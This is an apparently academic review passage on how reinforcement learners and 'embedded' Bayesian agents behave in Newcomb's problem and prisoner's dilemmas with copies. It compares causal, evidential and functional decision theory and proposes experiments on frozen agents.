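The same learner can take one box if the predictor works differently. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so a value-based learner takes one box. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified reinforcement learning reached the "maximum expected utility solution" in Newcomb's problem. In the older literature, that phrase usually means taking one box.

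The difference is whether the predictor knows the result of the agent's random draw or only its probabilities. This matters for copies too. If two copies draw their actions independently, defecting earns more on average than cooperating, so a value-based learner comes to defect. If they share random numbers, their actions always match, so cooperation always earns 3 and defection 1, and the same learner comes to cooperate. An experimenter could test this by changing only the random seeds.

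Neither outcome shows that the learner follows a particular decision theory. The average reward after an action is evidential because it reflects any correlation between the action and the opponent's choice. But when the opponent responds only to the learner's action probabilities, the sampled action adds no evidence about what the opponent will do, so evidential and causal reasoning about a single action lead to the same choice.

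Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid this problem. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. They also suggest training a network to predict a policy's reward from the policy itself, though it isn't clear how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also takes their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agent, built for small Newcomb-like problems, plans for the worst case among its uncertain beliefs.

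The source of the reward also affects what an agent chooses. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer scores each action by its expected value, the outcome can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as the agent's. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, the overseer can't see inside the closed box and scores the choice by causal reasoning. Taking both boxes then gets the higher score, so an agent that cares only about its score takes both, whatever its own theory. If the overseer instead opens the box and bases the score on what is inside, the agent's own theory determines its choice.

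### Agents that predict their own actions

Value-based learners can respond to a link between their own choice and another agent's only if the link affects the rewards they receive. An agent could also act on a belief about the link. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of agents that form and act on such beliefs by treating themselves as part of the world they predict.

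An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate from that environment. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own policy along with everything else, including the other agents. When it considers an action, it identifies which universes fit that action and predicts what the other agents do in them. If its own policy is independent of everything else under its initial beliefs, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent.

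The paper works through a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. The payoffs are 3 for defecting alone, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is its exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same set of policies. Let *m* be the probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in every round so far, against an opponent that did the same. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is:

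α / (α + (1 − α) × *m*)

The agent cooperates once this exceeds one half. Suppose α is 0.1. Then *m* has to fall below 1/9 before the agent cooperates. If *m* halves in each of the first few rounds, two such agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If at least 1/9 of the initial probability belongs to policies that always defect against a defector, *m* never falls below 1/9 and the agents defect forever.

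Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends on what they believed at the start. The paper argues for a high α because a universe with two identical agents is simpler, taking roughly half as much information to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But training may not give a neural network a preference for simplicity, and the paper does not settle how to make a network approximate such reasoning.

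### When beliefs go untested

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also defines a matching kind of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Suppose two agents play a single round, and each believes the other will cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself. Both cooperate, as both expected, and neither finds out what would have happened if it had defected. The paper proves that embedded agents in repeated games come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their initial beliefs give the actual universe positive probability and leave every action possible.

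An ordinary agent can also reach this cooperative equilibrium if it gives enough initial probability to an environment that copies its actions. It then falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other agent's, while the embedded agent treats its cooperation as evidence about a similar agent. The required initial probability is the same for both. Observing that two agents cooperate therefore can't show which of these beliefs they hold.

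Second, outside simple repeated games, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent might be convinced that any change in its behaviour would bring disaster, and so never make the change that would prove it wrong. Calling an outcome a subjective embedded equilibrium therefore explains little without independent evidence of what the agents believe.

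The paper also offers a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, in which all agents share assumptions about how their policies vary together. Mutual cooperation between twins in the one-shot dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium. But the theorist has to supply those assumptions, which include an answer to the disputed question of what the other agent would have done if this one had chosen differently.

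The paper argues that causal decision theory suits an agent acting on a system from outside, and that evidential reasoning suits an agent inside the system. Defenders of causal decision theory would reply that being part of the world doesn't let an agent influence a copy that has already chosen. The paper's idealised agents are impossible to compute, and they predict each other consistently only because they all rely on the same oracle, a device that answers questions no program can. The theory shows that cooperation based on similarity can be coherent, but it doesn't show that gradient training produces it.

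### Commitment or evidence?

Causal reasoning about commitments explains why transparent agents cooperate. Setting an agent's parameters before play causes the opponent to respond differently, just as throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken causes the other driver to swerve. The gradient of +0.5 measures this effect, and a causal reasoner choosing the parameters would change them in the same direction. This is the main objection to taking the cooperation as support for evidential decision theory, or for functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the output that would be best for its decision procedure to give wherever that procedure is running.

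The objection applies to every experiment in which training adjusts a policy that the opponent, or a signal, then responds to, including those with the fixed couplings of Todorov and colleagues and the networks in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. It applies even more strongly to Hutter's LOLA agents, which also affect each other's next update. We can't infer from these results how a trained agent would choose once its commitment can no longer influence anyone.

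An experimenter could find out by freezing the agents and giving them choices on which the theories disagree. The table shows what each theory recommends in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, assuming that any correlation is strong enough to matter.

| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a policy that the opponent will read | Cooperate conditionally | Cooperate conditionally | Cooperate conditionally |
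| An exact copy faces the same choice, and neither sees the other's move | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| The opponent predicted the agent's reply, and the agent can see that it has cooperated | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| A hidden factor makes the two choices match, though the agents decide by unrelated procedures | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

Parameter-level training resembles the first situation, in which the theories agree. None of the experiments with LOLA, fixed couplings or similarity-trained networks tested frozen agents in the other three. Kundu and colleagues asked language models about exact copies, but only to measure how much the models' answers agreed. The fourth situation is also the least clear, because some defenders of evidential decision theory argue that an agent that knows its own inclinations already has the evidence its choice would provide, and so should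 defect.

A frozen agent might also cooperate out of habit. If training rewarded cooperation with copies, the network may keep cooperating after the causal link has gone. It would then do what functional decision theory recommends without weighing the payoffs or the link. An experimenter could test for this by varying the payoffs and the strength of the link in games the agent never trained on. An evidential reasoner should cooperate on a weaker link when the other agent's cooperation is worth more. If the link strength at which the agent starts to cooperate shifts in this way, the agent is responding to the link rather than following a fixed rule.

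The test also needs a comparison opponent that cooperates just as often as the copy but independently of the agent. Otherwise the agent may only be responding to how often its opponent cooperates. Training should stop before the test, because value-based learning could lead the agents to defect or cooperate depending on whether the copies share their random draws. The opponent's move must not come from a simulation that the agent could mistake for the real game, since even a causal reasoner may then have good reason to cooperate.
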